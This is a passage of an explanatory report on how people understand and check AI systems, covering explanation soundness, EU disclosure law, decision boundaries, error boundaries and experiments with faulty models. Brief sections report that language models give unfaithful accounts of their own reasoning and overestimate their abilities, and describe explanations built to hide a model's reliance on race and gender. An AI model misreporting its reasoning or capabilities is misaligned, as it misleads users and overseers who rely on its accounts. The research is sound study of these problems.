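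No user needs answers to every question in the catalogue. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) links kinds of information to what people could do with them, which offers a way to choose among the questions. Someone who learns what consequences a system has for them might, for example, consult another person, ask for more information or stop using the system.

### Soundness and completeness

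An answer to any of these questions can be untrue or leave something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues call an explanation sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. "The insulin adviser recommends a higher dose above 26 °C" is sound but covers only one rule of six. "All nine factors influence the dose" mentions every factor but is unsound, because water, caffeine and mood have no effect.

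Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that differed in soundness and completeness. Completeness did more than soundness to improve participants' mental models. Very unsound explanations took more mental effort and made participants lose trust in them, which could lead users to ignore the explanations. The study was small, and a bad song recommendation does little harm, so this result may not hold for an insulin adviser, where a user who acts on one false statement could take the wrong dose.

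Later work is less favourable to completeness. Laato, Tiainen and colleagues (2022), in *How to explain AI systems to end users*, reviewed 25 studies with human participants and recommend explaining a system's key functions instead of the whole system. They note that the fullest explanation is not always the most useful. The two positions are easier to reconcile if an explanation can be complete about one aspect of a system without covering the rest. An AMS counsellor could benefit from a complete list of inputs, because any missing input might be the discriminatory one. The same counsellor could have no use for the exact weights. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, also treats an explanation's completeness and its contribution to understanding as separate criteria.

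An incomplete explanation is also less misleading if users are told that it is incomplete. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that organisations accompany explanations of individual decisions with information about the explanations' limits. For example, if a loan applicant is told that missed payments counted most in their refusal, the organisation could add a sentence saying that this may not be true of other applications.

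### How far anyone can know the inner workings

An explanation of a system with six rules can be both sound and complete, but an explanation of a large neural network cannot be both and still be short enough to read. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) divides technical transparency into simulatability (users can follow each step in their heads), decomposability (each component has an intuitive meaning), and algorithmic transparency (people can understand how the learning algorithm works). The AMS formula comes close to having all three, while large language models have little more than algorithmic transparency. Engineers can state exactly how training adjusts a language model's parameters, but not what most of them do afterwards.

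One common remedy is a surrogate, a simple model that researchers fit to the outputs of a complicated one. Suppose a short decision tree gives the same answer as a neural network in 95 cases out of 100. It misdescribes the network in the other five, and those may be the unusual cases where a user most needs to know what the network will do. Even in the 95, the tree may reach the same answer for different reasons. Karl made this kind of mistake when he correctly predicted the insulin adviser's summer advice from how much water he drank.

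Interpretability researchers try to look inside the network. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a substitute for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku out of components that are easier to interpret, and traced how these components affected one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

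People who ask an assistant to explain itself should therefore not assume that the answer is sound. The same caution applies to the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

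Specialists' knowledge is also partial. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their substitute components reproduced the original model imperfectly. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, but the tracing problem that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 remains. A company could give users a sound and nearly complete account of an assistant's standing instructions, tools and memory, but users and specialists have to rely largely on tests of behaviour to understand the model itself.

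### Model cards, system cards and registers

Developers publish some of what they know in standard documents. A model card is a short report on a machine-learning model. According to Laato and colleagues, it describes the data used to train and test the model, and can include explanations and visualisations. A system card is usually longer. Leading AI companies publish one with each major model, describing how they tested its abilities and risks and what safeguards they added.

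*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* recommends somewhat fuller documentation, covering the training data, the training algorithm, the role of each component and how to interpret the outputs. The model's developer cannot provide all of this alone. If a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model, that company's system card will not contain the bank's standing instructions or describe its document collection, so only the bank can tell its customers about them.

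Some public bodies keep public registers of the algorithmic systems they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that different readers need different information and that organisations hesitate to disclose everything. Registers could also become another burden for citizens, who may be poorly prepared to understand them. A long system card could have the same problem, since it serves researchers and journalists better than someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

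### What organisations have to disclose in the European Union

Most of these documents are voluntary, but European law gives some people a right to information. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about people.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract that cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation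 has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the Court insists on soundness but not on completeness. It suggests a counterfactual explanation about one customer, so a firm may be able to comply without helping that customer understand the system as a whole.

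*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions are also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They do not cover a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee rubber-stamps it. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in case C-634/21, when it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

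The EU's AI Act adds duties, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services. They also include systems that are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products.

| Provision | Who should benefit | What they should be able to learn | Applies from |
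|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | People subject to certain automated decisions | The logic involved and the expected consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers, meaning those who use a high-risk system professionally | Its purpose, capabilities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system | Its capacities and limitations, and the danger of automation bias | The same dates as Article 13 |
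| AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to certain decisions based on an Annex III system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Articles 13 and 14 come closest to requiring system understanding. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover topics including a system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, training data. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand it well enough to monitor it, disregard its output or stop it. Both articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national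 authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by that month.

Under the amendment, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by the later dates only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also weakened a duty that directly concerned users' knowledge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only have to take measures that support staff in developing that knowledge.

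Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the amendment did not postpone that part of the Act. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether anyone can successfully invoke the article before then.

The eventual value of Article 86 is also in dispute. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, demands explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the practical effect to be limited, because the GDPR already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could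 still help a loan applicant whose case a bank employee decided on an AI system's recommendation. But changing the law's wording does not remove a problem that Edwards and Veale raised in 2017 and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recalls, which is that even an accurate account of what influenced a decision is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

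A patient who uses an insulin adviser at home gains little from these provisions. The AI Act does not count people who use a system for private purposes as deployers, and Article 86 does not apply because no deployer is making a decision about the patient. What the patient can learn about the adviser's rules depends mostly on the separate law on medical devices, which requires instructions for use, and on what the manufacturer chooses to add.

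## Knowing which types of decisions a system makes

"Types of decisions" can mean the outputs a system can give, the situations that lead to each output, or the authority an output has. Authority here means whether the output is advice, a decision that a person can veto, or an action that the system carries out by itself. A decision type, as defined above, pairs an output with a situation. Users also need to know about authority, and they can know any one of these three things without the others.

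### Outputs, situations and authority

In van der Waa and colleagues' experiments, the insulin adviser can only recommend a higher or lower dose than usual. It can't recommend an exact dose, so a patient advised to take more still has to work out whether that means one extra unit or five. It also can't recommend the usual dose. The researchers included that option in their description of the imagined product but left it out of the experiments to keep the task simple for people without diabetes. A patient who doesn't know that the option is missing will misread the advice when the usual dose would be right, taking "higher" to mean that the usual dose is too low.

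*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation that lists the possible outputs next to the current one. Its example is a program that recognises whether someone is sitting, standing or walking. A user who has never seen the list might search the program's records for a bicycle ride, find none, and conclude that the sensor is broken.

Six conditions trigger the adviser's two outputs, a lower or a higher dose. A patient who doesn't know them cannot predict that a short night's sleep will change the advice, or notice when the advice doesn't fit the rules. But knowing all six is often not enough, because the rules don't determine the advice when they conflict, as on the hot evening after three units of alcohol. Each condition either holds or does not, which makes 64 combinations. The rules determine the advice in only 14 of these: seven where only conditions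 for a lower dose hold, and seven where only conditions for a higher dose hold. In 49 others, at least one condition of each kind holds, so the rules conflict. In the last, no condition holds and no rule applies. The combinations are not equally likely, and the descriptions in the experiment mentioned only three factors at a time, so fewer conflicts were possible than in a real patient's day, when more factors can apply at once.

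The adviser only makes suggestions, and the patient decides. Austria's AMS algorithm would have had more authority, because counsellors would have had to justify overruling its group assignments. If a manufacturer connected the adviser to an insulin pump, its output would be carried out automatically, though the two possible outputs and six conditions would stay the same. A patient who mistook this automatic action for a suggestion might inject the extra insulin by hand and receive it twice. Conversely, a job-seeker who believes that the computer's assignment is final will not ask the counsellor to overrule it.

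### Decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the place where a small change in the input changes the output. For the adviser's temperature rule, it is 26 °C. With two factors, the boundary is a line on a graph, and with hundreds, it is a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

"If... then..." rules state the boundary between decisions, while examples leave the user to infer it. Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two explanations of the same advice, using different temperatures from those in the experiments. In the rule-based explanation, the adviser recommends a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 °C, and would have recommended a normal dose above 30 °C. In the example-based explanation, it is 8 °C today, a lower dose proved correct yesterday at 7 °C, and a normal dose proved correct two months ago at 31 °C. These examples show only that the boundary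 lies somewhere between 8 and 31 °C, if temperature was what made the difference. More examples would narrow the range, but the user would have to remember and compare them. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore suspect that the participants who saw examples might have done better with more time to learn.

The rule in this illustration also leaves a gap at 20 °C. A rule fixes the boundary exactly only if its two halves meet. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, points out that rules make it easier to reason about what would have to change. In its example, a rule puts a person's diabetes risk above 80 per cent if their blood sugar is high and they are overweight. Such a person can see that losing weight would take them outside this rule, but not what risk the system would then estimate or what level of blood sugar counts as high.

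### The question bank

The question bank by Liao and colleagues includes several ways for users to ask about a system's outputs and boundaries. The researchers first listed the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, grouped by kind of explanation. They then compared this list with 170 user questions from their interviews with designers. Of these, 124 fitted the list's nine categories, 22 concerned only one product, such as a request for the summary of an article, and 24 led to five new forms of question. Six of the nine categories directly concern decision types.

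| Category | What the user asks | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What kind of output does the system give, and what is the scope of its capability? | The possible outputs |
| How | What is the system's overall logic? | Which situations lead to which output, in general |
| Why not | Why did this case not get the output I expected? | What separates two outputs in this case |
| What if | What would the output be if this case were different? | The output in one other situation |
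| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different output? | The shortest way across the boundary |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the output? | How far the case is from the boundary |

No category covers authority. The closest questions are in the output category, and are about how the output affects other parts of the system and how best to use it. Designers reported the question about use more often than any request for a description of the output, but researchers who develop explanation methods have tended to neglect this category.

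Sipos and colleagues found the question bank's wording too narrow when they used it with the art historians. They took "What kind of output does the system give?" to refer only to the form of the output, such as images, text or probabilities, so they added a question about its scope, such as whether the recommended pictures come only from certain periods. A historian who doesn't know that a collection stops at 1900 could mistake an empty result for evidence that no later artist used a motif.

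"Why not" questions are hard to answer because users often don't state the output they expected. The insulin adviser has only one alternative output, but if a system chose among ten doses, the user could have any of the other nine in mind. One designer in the study by Liao and colleagues had tried a popular explanation method on a tool for managing clothing sales. The method identified the boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

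The designers recalled only three "what if" and "how to be" questions from users. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues suggest that people may ask for them more once they know they exist. A "what if" answer covers a single situation, so users need several to find where the system's decision changes. A patient could locate the 26 °C threshold within a range of 40 degrees in about six questions by halving the range each time, but only if they already suspected that temperature mattered and kept everything else the same. Lim and colleagues note that some users prefer to try out a new situation and then ask why the system responded as it did. This approach works for a phone app but is dangerous when insulin is involved.

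### What doctors and teachers would do with the answers

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* examines what people do with an explanation. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in courses. Both groups talked through a mock-up of the screen. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 60 actions and 12 categories of information.

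Three entries closely match the three meanings. "Know possible outcomes" means identifying at least two outputs or outcomes that could occur. "Set expectations about an outcome" means coming to believe that a certain outcome will occur under certain conditions. "Understand decision-making responsibilities" means working out what a person is allowed to control or decide. For instance, one teacher stressed that counsellors should consult teachers before using the system's output to place a student. Eleven of the 14 participants wanted information about how other inputs would lead to different results, ten of them so that they would know the possible outcomes.

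The catalogue also distinguishes between outputs, decisions and outcomes, since the word "decision" can be used for all three. If the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, that is the output. The doctor's choice to prescribe 50 mg is the decision, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome. However, the entry "know possible outcomes" covers both outputs and outcomes, so a doctor could satisfy it by listing two doses without knowing what either would do to the patient.

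The researchers count knowing something as an action because such "mental state actions" guide what people then do. They recorded 2,190 mentions of these and 470 of all other actions. The counts are based on what 14 people said they would do with a screen that did not respond to them, and don't measure how often doctors and teachers act this way at work.

### Systems without a fixed list of outputs

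*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes the question bank as a tool for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Such a model usually outputs a number or one of a fixed set of labels. A general-purpose assistant can produce almost any text, so its possible outputs can't usefully be listed. Its users instead need to know which tasks it does well and when it fails. What it is allowed to do can also change within one conversation. It may suggest wording for an email, prepare the email for approval, or send it, and a user who mistakes one arrangement for another may accidentally let it send an unfinished draft to a client.

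Nobody can try every task, so people judge an assistant's abilities from the answers they have seen. They judge other people the same way, because someone who can solve university physics problems can probably do school arithmetic. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

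Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

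For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. This need not contradict the 2023 finding, because people have no reason to change their minds after an answer they expected. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Using a statistical model trained on the judgements, the researchers estimated that the average chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

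Some of the inferences were reasonable but false. People who saw the model Llama 2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a piece of arithmetic, which it got wrong. It also kept track of which positions the players held in one football puzzle, then failed on another with almost the same wording. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and today's assistants are unlikely to stumble over these particular questions. The argument that Vafa and colleagues build on them does not depend on the model, though. They measure how well a model *f* performs in the hands of a user as

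Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all questions *x*, *h* is the share of each question among those the user gives the model, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at all calculus will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. If the user concludes that the second model can do any mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds, it will get a third of the answers wrong. The more capable model does worse because its abilities are harder to guess.

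Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models. When trusting a right answer and doubting a wrong one counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When doubting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last, but only slightly behind the best model (0.379 versus 0.392). These expectations also came from the statistical model of people's judgements, each based on a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds of answers and may learn where an assistant is weak.

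People also misjudge what a model will choose when there is no right answer. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual average choice. Someone who lets an assistant choose for them, assuming it will choose as a person would, may therefore get an unexpected result.

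This can happen to specialists too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey participants, warns that human-like answers can lead researchers to expect a model to generalise as people do. It cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared a model's predictions with human responses in new scenarios. *Position* (2026) calls for systematic tests of behaviour before companies release AI agents, partly because people often overestimate what such systems can do. It cites earlier work by Vafa and colleagues as evidence of this overestimation and reports no new measurements.

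An assistant that is asked whether it can do a task is likely to be overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, and several became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete, though newer and larger models were generally no better at this. An assistant's doubts about a task therefore deserve some attention, even if its confidence does not. Someone who wants to hand over their bookkeeping would learn more by testing the assistant on several months of last year's accounts, for which they already have the correct figures.

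## Validating the system: how users check whether it works as it should

Someone who tries out an assistant on last year's accounts before giving it this year's is validating it for one purpose, bookkeeping. Checking a single answer, for example by adding up one column by hand, shows whether that total is right but reveals little about the next one. Developers also test whole systems, usually by counting how often the output is right on cases they have collected, but users have different cases, and errors have different consequences for them.

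Users can compare the system's rules with what they know of the subject, monitor its track record, or try inputs chosen to expose faults. They usually need some idea of the right answer, which is a problem for people who turned to the system because they didn't know it.

### Comparing the rules with knowledge of the subject

In the first insulin experiment, the adviser's rules were correct by definition. In the second, van der Waa and colleagues still judged correctness by those rules but gave the adviser three different thresholds.

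| Factor | Correct rule | Adviser's rule | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned physical exercise | Lower dose above 17 minutes | Lower dose above 20 minutes | Over 17 and up to 20 minutes |
| Environmental temperature | Higher dose above 26 °C | Higher dose above 31 °C | Over 26 °C and up to 31 °C |
| Anticipated tension level | Higher dose above 3 | Higher dose above 4 | Level 4 |

The rules for alcohol, illness and sleep stayed the same, so the adviser's errors lie in the three gaps between its thresholds and the correct ones. At 29 °C, if nothing else affects the dose, the correct rules call for a higher dose, but the adviser's temperature rule does not apply until 31 °C. A patient who knows both thresholds can tell in advance that the advice is unreliable on such a day, and that temperature is no reason to doubt it at 24 °C or 34 °C. The adviser may still be right inside a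 gap. For example, at 29 °C after five hours' sleep, both sets of rules call for a higher dose because of the sleep rule.

A patient who knew all the correct rules would not need the adviser, but people can find a fault with much less knowledge. For example, someone who has learned from experience that an 18-minute walk home lowers their need for insulin has reason to object to the exercise rule, even if they know nothing about heat or tension.

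Without such experience, the same patient would probably find nothing wrong in the adviser's rules, because 20 minutes sounds as sensible as 17. Comparing rules with general knowledge works better for catching obvious errors, such as a rule that raises the dose when the patient is cheerful. The comparison can also mislead users, because a correct rule may surprise someone whose beliefs are mistaken.

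### Watching the record

The participants in the second experiment did not receive the correct rules. In each of 18 situations, they saw the adviser's recommendation, made a decision, and then learned whether their decision was correct. The adviser was right in 12 situations and wrong in six.

Suppose that a real patient saw the same record over 18 typical meals. The observed accuracy *p* is 12/18, or 67 per cent, but luck could have pushed it above or below the adviser's long-run accuracy. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this kind of uncertainty, gives a plausible range:

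( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *n* is the number of cases, 18, and *z* is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95 per cent. The range runs from about 44 to 84 per cent, so the record is consistent with an adviser that is right half the time and with one that is right five times in six. To narrow the range to about plus or minus five percentage points, the patient would need about 340 cases, or nearly four months of advice at three meals a day. Even a perfect record over 60 cases would not show that an adviser never errs, because one that errs once in 20 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of being right 60 times in a row.

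On average, participants estimated the adviser's accuracy at 74.8 per cent, with estimates ranging from 50 to 95 per cent. Its actual accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in estimating accuracy from 18 cases. But every participant had seen the same proportion of errors, so the overestimate cannot be explained by some of them seeing fewer errors by chance.

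Participants' prior expectations of such a system may have influenced their estimates. In the first experiment, where the adviser was always right but nobody received feedback, the average estimate was 75.2 per cent. If people start with a guess of about 75 per cent, the 18 cases with feedback in the second experiment hardly changed it. The feedback may have made people's estimates more similar, since the standard deviation was 8.8 points in the second experiment and 12.8 in the first. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is only a possible interpretation.

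Real patients would find the record harder to interpret than participants did. The researchers told participants which decisions were correct, but patients would have to judge from their glucose readings, and a high reading after dinner could result from a wrong dose, a larger meal or a missed walk. The record also covers only situations that have already occurred. A patient who starts using the adviser in November won't learn about the temperature gap from it until the weather gets warm.

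### Learning where a system errs

Even an exact overall accuracy figure would be of limited use to this patient, because the adviser's errors are concentrated in a few kinds of situation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. This differs from the decision boundary, where the output changes. The insulin adviser's decision boundary for temperature is at 31 °C, but its errors fall between 26 °C and 31 °C, so its error boundary has two edges.

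Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn error boundaries with a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its judgement or had the answer computed for free. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers generated the definition of a defect at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn from Marvin's record alone.

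One player's Marvin was always wrong about small circles. She first learned to reject its judgement of small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only worked out after about 45 rounds that colour did not matter. Across players, scores were higher when a single description, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when two were needed. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features.

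Players learned much better when Marvin's errors were consistent. When it erred only on objects that fitted the description, players increasingly made the right choice, even if Marvin was sometimes right about such objects. In another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that did not, the share of correct choices stayed close to 50 per cent. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, so players in general may learn more slowly than these results suggest. The insulin adviser's errors would probably be hard to learn too, since they need three separate descriptions.

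People who know an AI's error boundary can avoid situations where it fails, as well as reject its bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game with an AI designed to fail in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI. Researchers still know little about which error patterns are easiest to learn, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared them.

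Developers could tell users about the patterns they find in testing, so that users don't have to discover every one themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. A manufacturer that knew about the temperature gap could warn patients that the adviser often recommends too little insulin between 26 and 31 °C. This would spare them a summer of wrong doses, but only if the manufacturer had looked for the fault and was willing to publish it.

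### Trying chosen inputs

If the adviser accepts hypothetical situations, a patient can check how temperature affects its recommendations without waiting for a hot day. The patient can enter 25, 29 and 33 °C, keep everything else the same, and compare the results without injecting anything.

Whether users find a fault depends heavily on which inputs they test. Suppose the patient tests the exercise rule with ten whole numbers of minutes, picked at random from 0 to 60. Only 18, 19 and 20 can expose the fault, so the chance of missing it is (58/61)¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The patient who knows about the 18-minute walk would find it on the first test. Cases close to a suspected limit are therefore better for finding a fault, while typical cases are better for estimating how often it will matter.

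Users can run some tests without knowing the right answer. If a hiring system ranks an applicant lower after she changes only her first name, it has a fault, whatever her correct rank is. Likewise, a patient who knows that mood should not affect a system's recommendation can change only the mood entered and see whether the recommendation changes.

### What lay users ask for

*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which reports the study behind *EUCA*, offers some evidence of which checks people would choose. In 2019, the researchers interviewed 32 adults without technical knowledge of AI in one metropolitan area. Participants considered systems that estimated house prices, predicted diabetes risk, drove a car or recognised birds. They first said what information they would want for purposes such as deciding how far to trust the system, then chose from cards showing different kinds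 of explanation.

Most participants in a study by Jin and colleagues wanted to know how well the system performed. The study distinguishes stated performance, a figure from earlier tests, from observed performance, which people see for themselves. To assess observed performance, users need to compare the system's answers with their own judgement or another reliable source. One participant said that information about the self-driving car would not be enough: "I would want to be in one car". To decide whether to trust a system, participants chose the card about performance in 20 of 38 cases and the card about the influence of each feature in 17.

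Many users also wanted to compare the features that mattered most to the system's output with their own ranking of what should matter. Others would have checked the input to see whether the AI had all the information they had. A single accuracy figure would not address users' concerns about safety and bias. For safety, they wanted tests in a variety of conditions, including extreme ones. For bias, they wanted to know whether people like themselves were in the training data and whether the system worked equally well for them.

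Some participants relied on weaker signs. Several trusted a system more if its developers had trained it on a large dataset, but a large dataset may still contain few people like the user. Others looked for reviews, official approval or a company with a good reputation. This is reasonable when users cannot test the system themselves, but their judgement is then only as good as someone else's validation. The participants were imagining what they would do, and most had no experience of AI at work or at home, so the study shows what they thought they needed, not which checks would have helped them.

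### Experiments with faulty models

Researchers have tested more directly whether explanations help people notice that a system is faulty. They typically train a model to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Models also learn to rely on such cues by accident. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner.

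In a well-known experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to recognise snow. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, first without explanations and then with the image regions that had influenced each prediction.

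| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant. They also answered twice about the same pictures, with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

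Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people who were not machine-learning experts. Two models sorted texts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first had learned to use irrelevant details, such as authors' names and email headers. The researchers had removed many of these details from the second model's training data. The first model was more accurate on test texts from the original source (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on websites from elsewhere (57.3 per cent against 69.0). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original source alone would therefore have picked the wrong model. Most participants who saw which words influenced the models correctly picked the second as the better one for real use. They did best when the texts they saw had been selected to cover many of the influential words.

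Participants could do this because the explanations showed the faults. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations that hid them. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations that each matched the model's predictions in at least 97 per cent of cases.

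| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1 per cent |
| An explanation with race, gender and the desired facts | 10 per cent |
| An explanation with none of these | 70 per cent |
| An explanation with only the desired facts | 88 per cent |

Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the differences are very large. They appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

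An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still identify the wrong feature. Suppose that two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. A model that outputs yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0 will then agree in every case with an explanation that predicts yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0. Users can't tell from past cases which feature the model uses, but they can find out by testing a case where *x*₁ is positive and *x*₂ is negative, if the system accepts one. Letting users ask their own questions may help for a similar reason. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six students explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated different races, only one trusted the model.

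Adebayo and colleagues studied users who don't know what fault to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some models were sound and others relied on a spurious cue. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible cues. Participants saw highlighted image regions, scores for how much named concepts such as stripes influenced a prediction, the training images that had influenced it most, or no explanation. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

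| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty models, but their typical answer was still the middle of the scale. People shown influential training images gave the same median answer for sound and faulty models. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models, and a concept can be scored only after someone has named it. In separate computer tests, highlighting methods marked a visible cue even when the model did not rely on it, so a user who trusted them might reject a sound system.

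*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It measures whether explanations of sound and faulty models differ. Users can detect a fault only if there is a measurable difference, but they also have to notice that difference and understand what it means.

Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler method to confirm which of their own models were faulty. They added the cue to images that lacked it, and classed a model as faulty if it switched to the answer associated with the cue more than 85 per cent of the time. Users who suspect a cue could often do the same, for instance by pasting snow behind a husky, but it is harder to work out which cue to test.

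### General-purpose models

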